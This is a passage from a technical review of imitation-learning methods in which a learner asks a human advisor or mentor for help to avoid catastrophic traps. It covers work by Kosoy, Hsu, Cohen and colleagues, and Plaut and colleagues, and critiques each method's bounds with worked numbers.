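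The same reader asked why the learner wouldn't always ask, since asking does little harm compared with a disaster. Kosoy answered that every loss in this framework is finite. Falling into a trap loses at most all of the future value, so the learner can accept a small enough chance of it. A designer who wants fewer questions can add a penalty for each one.

In a comment on the second post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to cover only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps. He quoted a step in the proof that assumes all states are reachable from the start. The objection seems mistaken, because that step removes only the states the learner could never reach. The lift shaft can be reached from the landing, so it stays in the environment even though the landing can't be reached from the shaft.

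Another comment was about harms that end quickly. The first post defines a condition for events that a learner can avoid for a long time without losing much value, such as sabotage of the advisor's messages. The commenter argued that being hit in the face with a brick on the second round would count as avoidable even for a learner that is always hit. This misreads the definition, which requires some policy to keep the event unlikely for much longer than the horizon. But the comment is right that the regret bound allows brief harms. If each collision with a crate costs the robot 10 units of reward, 20 collisions cost 200 units, or 0.02% of the reward available over a million steps, so a learner can meet the bound and still have all 20. The theory protects against traps, but a designer who also wants to limit minor damage needs to add a cost budget.

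The most basic question in these discussions was why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. An operator who acts sensibly when working alone may not do so after the learner has changed the situation. One critic gave the example of an AI system halfway through a plan to build a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Another participant proposed that the advisor keep a written diary of its reasoning. A learner that imitates the advisor would then have to keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it before taking over. The critic answered that this amounts to requiring transparency. Nobody in the exchange offered a formal analysis.

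Kosoy concedes much of this point. In the first post, Kosoy calls it unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the true environment, but argues that some such assumption is unavoidable because what people know about traps limits what anyone can guarantee. Kosoy also proves a version there for an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. The learner then does as well as possible by those beliefs, so if the advisor wrongly believes that the left door is safe, the robot may go through it. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions another variant in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the advisor couldn't prevent alone.

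### Letting the discriminator decide when to ask

Adversarial imitation already trains a discriminator, which could also be used to determine when the learner should ask an expert. *A New Framework for Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning* (Hsu, 2019) uses the discriminator as a safety classifier. At each step, the discriminator scores the policy's proposed action. If the score D is below a threshold τ, the learner asks the expert and takes the expert's action. Otherwise it takes its own. The policy then trains on the usual AIRL reward.

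Hsu suggests either fixing τ in advance or resetting it regularly so that it covers the lowest 2% or 5% of recent scores. The learner also asks the expert questions unrelated to immediate safety. At intervals, it clusters the stored states by which states tend to follow them and asks for the best action at the centre of each cluster. It then adds the answers to the expert data.

The tests used a ten-by-ten grid maze and a car-racing game with image input. Hsu reports that the method learned from fewer queries than asking at random or asking where the learner was most uncertain, and that it can also learn to avoid unsafe states. But the maze contains nothing dangerous, since an agent that hits a wall stays where it is, and Hsu gives no count of unsafe states when describing the experiments.

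The threshold rule offers little protection early in training, when the robot needs it most. In the published algorithm, τ starts at 0, and D, being a probability, is never below 0, so the untrained policy at first acts without asking. Setting τ at the lowest 5% of scores helps only slightly. On the ten-step ledge, a quarter of an untrained policy's actions are fatal. Even if the discriminator ranked every fatal action below every safe one, the learner would ask about only 5% of its actions and still carry out the remaining fatal ones, which make up 20% of all its actions. Its chance of crossing the ledge would rise from 5.6% to about 11%. Late in training, this setting still makes the learner ask about 5% of its actions, even if none of them are dangerous.

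A fixed threshold would avoid the quota, but the score would still measure resemblance to the expert, not harm. The score can be high for a hazard that neither the expert nor the learner has visited, which is where the robot should ask. It also changes with how often the learner takes an action, even if the risk stays the same. Once the learner matches the expert, the lowest 5% of scores are mostly noise.

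Hsu presents the discriminator as an improvement on Zhang and Cho's earlier safety classifier, which learns to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the expert's. The classifier doesn't measure harm either, but it seems the better choice for deciding when to ask the overseer, because its target doesn't depend on how often the learner visits a state.

The published algorithm also mislabels the expert's actions when the expert takes over. It stores them with the learner's data, which trains the discriminator to classify them as non-expert. Adding these actions to the expert data would correct this, although Hsu warns that changing the expert data too often can make GAIL unstable.

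### Asking when plausible experts disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, base the decision to ask on uncertainty about the expert. Their learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever the expert acts. At each step, it considers only the credible models, those with a posterior probability of at least α times the combined probability of all models ranked at or above them. It then sets

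P(take action a) = min over credible models of the probability that the expert would take a,

and asks with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose one credible model assigns probability 0.9 to the expert going left and 0.1 to the expert going right, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes each action with the smaller of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1, and it asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. At the two doors, if one credible model assigns zero probability to the expert going left and another assigns zero to the expert going right, both minimums are zero and the robot always asks.

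The minimum protects the learner as long as the true model is credible. The learner then takes any action by itself no more often than the expert would. Including the times when the expert takes over, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the expert's, where θ is the probability of asking. If the expert makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 steps and θ is 0.3, the mistake happens at most 1.3 times in 1,000. These factors multiply over time, so the proof also has to show that the learner eventually asks rarely. Cohen and colleagues prove that

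E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior probability of the true model. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking entirely. The true model stays credible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w.

With four actions, w at 0.01 and α at 0.0001, the true model stays credible with probability at least 99%. But the limit on the sum is then about 10^16, which would allow a learner to ask in 10% of steps for 10^19 steps. The resulting limit on accidents is also loose. For a harm the expert might cause within 1,000 steps, the limit is useful only if the expert's probability of causing it is below about e^(−21,000,000). The limit is much stronger for harms the expert would never cause. The learner has zero probability of causing one while the true model is credible, so its total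 risk in this example is at most 1%.

In a small simulation, the method did far better than the bound. The learner recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave for good once it became clear that the recommendations didn't follow the agent's usual pattern. With about half a million models of the agent, the learner asked the agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The models included the true one, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often infeasible with a real person. They also assume that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action. An operator who drives more cautiously after taking over from a robot would break that assumption.

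Earlier experiments that Cohen and colleagues review used simpler signs of uncertainty. Menda and others let the expert take over when several trained imitators disagreed. Hoque and others had the imitator keep asking the expert until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold. This led to more questions but in fewer, longer spells, which are often more convenient for the expert. The environment restarted in all of these experiments.

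### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that advice carries over to similar situations, rather than requiring a probability for every possible expert. At each step, the learner may query a mentor, who shows the action he would take. The learner never observes an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe, but tries to maximise the product of these chances over all T steps. The learner's total probability of catastrophe has to approach the mentor's, whereas the usual goal in online learning, a low average loss, would allow 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps.

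The local generalization assumption is that if the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This is a strong requirement near an edge. If an action that is right at one point would be fatal two centimetres away, L must be at least 50 per metre.

Plaut and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner whose queries become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each mistake carries an average risk of only about 1 in 40,000,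 but the learner makes some 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At occasional random steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree. At other steps, it picks a candidate policy and finds the nearest situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor, and otherwise it acts. A new learner has no recorded situations, so it asks at its first step, whereas Hsu's learner would act alone.

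The candidate weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they make the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of queries approach zero as T grows.

This result covers only catastrophe, and a robot that never moves may avoid every catastrophe without reaching its dock. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high reward, and the 2025 paper shows that it can, even in an environment that contains traps, has infinitely many states and never restarts. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so any reward the learner loses by falling down the shaft counts against it. The paper proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 paper also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

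Both results weaken quickly as the number of measurements that describe a situation increases. The table shows the main terms for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements | Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | Queries to the mentor (2024) | Reward lost, in steps (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 464,000 | 251,000 |

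Describing the wheeled robot's position, heading and speed alone takes four measurements. On these figures, the robot would query the mentor at nearly half its steps and still add a 22% risk of catastrophe. A camera image has thousands of measurements, so the method would need a much shorter description of the scene, in which nearby points require the same action.

Unlike Kosoy's theory, the 2025 result doesn't require finite lists of states and hypotheses. That matters for a real robot, which will probably never be in exactly the same state twice. But the learner in the 2025 result only has to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can eventually do much better than its advisor, provided that the advisor never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action.
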